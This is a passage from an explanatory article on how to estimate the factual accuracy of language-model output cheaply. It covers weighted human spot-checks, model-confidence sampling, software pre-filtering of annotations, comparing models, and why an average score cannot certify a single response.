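Here c is 1 if people checked the claim and 0 if they didn't. Suppose people check 10% of the rejected claims and 1% of the accepted ones. They would typically find 50 wrong verdicts among the 200 rejected claims they checked, each counting for 10, and 5 among the 80 accepted claims they checked, each counting for 100. The two corrections cancel out, and the estimate is 80%.

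Those weights of 100 make the estimate unstable, because finding six wrong acceptances instead of five would move it by a full point. At this ratio, a standard error of 2 points takes about 385 checks, compared with 250 for random checking. In their 2025 paper on cost, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the probability of a check should generally rise with the square root of the expected squared error. The software is wrong on 25% of the claims it rejects and about 6% of those it accepts. The square root of that fourfold difference is two, so people should check rejected claims only twice as often as accepted ones. That takes 225 checks, 25 fewer than random checking. The reduction is larger when most of the software's mistakes fall in a group that the evaluator can identify beforehand.

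A language model's stated confidence is a poor guide to which claims people should check. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) tested using GPT-4o's stated confidence to set each item's chance of being checked in three labelling tasks, including whether news headlines contained misinformation. The resulting confidence intervals were often wide, because items with a very small chance of being checked got very large weights when they were chosen. A more cautious version of the method was essentially never worse than random sampling.

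Reweighting also fails if some claims have no chance of being checked. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a common strategy in which people label only the items with the lowest confidence. No weight can correct for the confident mistakes, because nobody looks at them. Another strategy in the paper chooses 10% of the sample uniformly at random, so every item has a chance of being labeled.

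Huang and colleagues set quotas by importance when they chose sentences from the research reports. In their example, 40% of the checks go to claims at the highest of five importance levels and none to the lowest. Such quotas make sense for building a difficult test set, but they can't measure the accuracy of a whole report because they leave out the least important claims.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* audited equal numbers of claims that VeriScore had marked as supported and unsupported. Where the two annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" verdicts and 65% of the "unsupported" ones. Without weights, about 66% of this balanced sample would count as supported. If VeriScore had accepted 80% of all the claims, weighting the sample to match would raise the figure to about 85%.

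For very small budgets, Unell and colleagues accept some bias in their estimate. Their method, Metric Match, measures how closely a software judge's scores follow human ones. It draws 20 random subsets and picks the one where the judge's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. People label only that subset. This reduced the labels needed by 32.5% on average and saved $1,041.67 on one medical dataset. These savings apply to testing a judge, not to measuring a model's factual precision.

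### Letting software label the easy cases

Software can also make the final decision on some items and leave the rest to people. *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this for 112,276 events mentioned in texts. The annotators judged whether a text presents an event as having happened, as possible or as not having happened. This differs from checking whether the event really happened, but both tasks require finding rare exceptions cheaply.

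GPT-3.5 first labelled the training portion. People skipped the 16,950 events it marked as facts and labelled the other 56,989, along with all the events in the validation and test sets. The filter saved about $2,500, or 15% of the annotation cost.

That is a small saving, given that 94% of the events turned out to be facts and a perfect filter could have skipped them all. Li and colleagues chose a cautious filter because any exception it skipped would stay mislabelled. In a pilot with 500 events, the filter caught 97% of the exceptions but recognised only 16.5% of the facts. A simpler prompt recognised 89% of the facts and would have saved far more, but it caught only 27% of the exceptions. The caution worked, since a later review of 50 training documents found that less than 2% of the labels were wrong.

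A stronger model would probably allow a better trade-off today. But the trade-off is stricter here than in prediction-powered inference, where a random sample of human checks can correct the software's average without anyone finding the individual mistakes.

### Measuring an average and certifying a response

Sampling suits a developer who wants to know a model's overall accuracy. Comparing two models takes more checks. If each score has a standard error of 2 points and the samples are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a difference of less than about 5.5 points could be due to chance.

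Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number of human labels needed to compare them. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) extends the method to these paired responses and tests it on six sets of machine translations. The share of labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the human and automatic differences in the two models' scores. Two models rarely make the same claims, so a factuality comparison would have to pair whole responses, and people would have to check enough claims in each response to score it.

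Even a very precise estimate of a model's average accuracy isn't enough for a reader who has to rely on one particular response. If each response makes 35 claims, and each claim is independently 98% likely to be true, about half of the responses contain at least one false claim, and the average doesn't show which ones.

Having people check only the claims the software rejects doesn't solve this either. When the software with 98% agreement checks a model whose claims are 80% true, about 1 in 80 of the claims it accepts is false. A response with 35 claims has about 28 accepted ones, so roughly 30% of such responses would still contain a false claim that no person had checked.

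To certify a response, people therefore need to check every claim that could do harm if wrong, including those the software accepts. This can be cheaper than checking everything. In the Japanese study, checking only the direct answers to the user's question, roughly three claims per response, would have cost about $22 instead of $86. But a supplementary claim can be dangerous too, such as a wrong dose in an answer about whether a medicine is available without a prescription, so the choice of which claims to check has to depend on what a reader might do with them.
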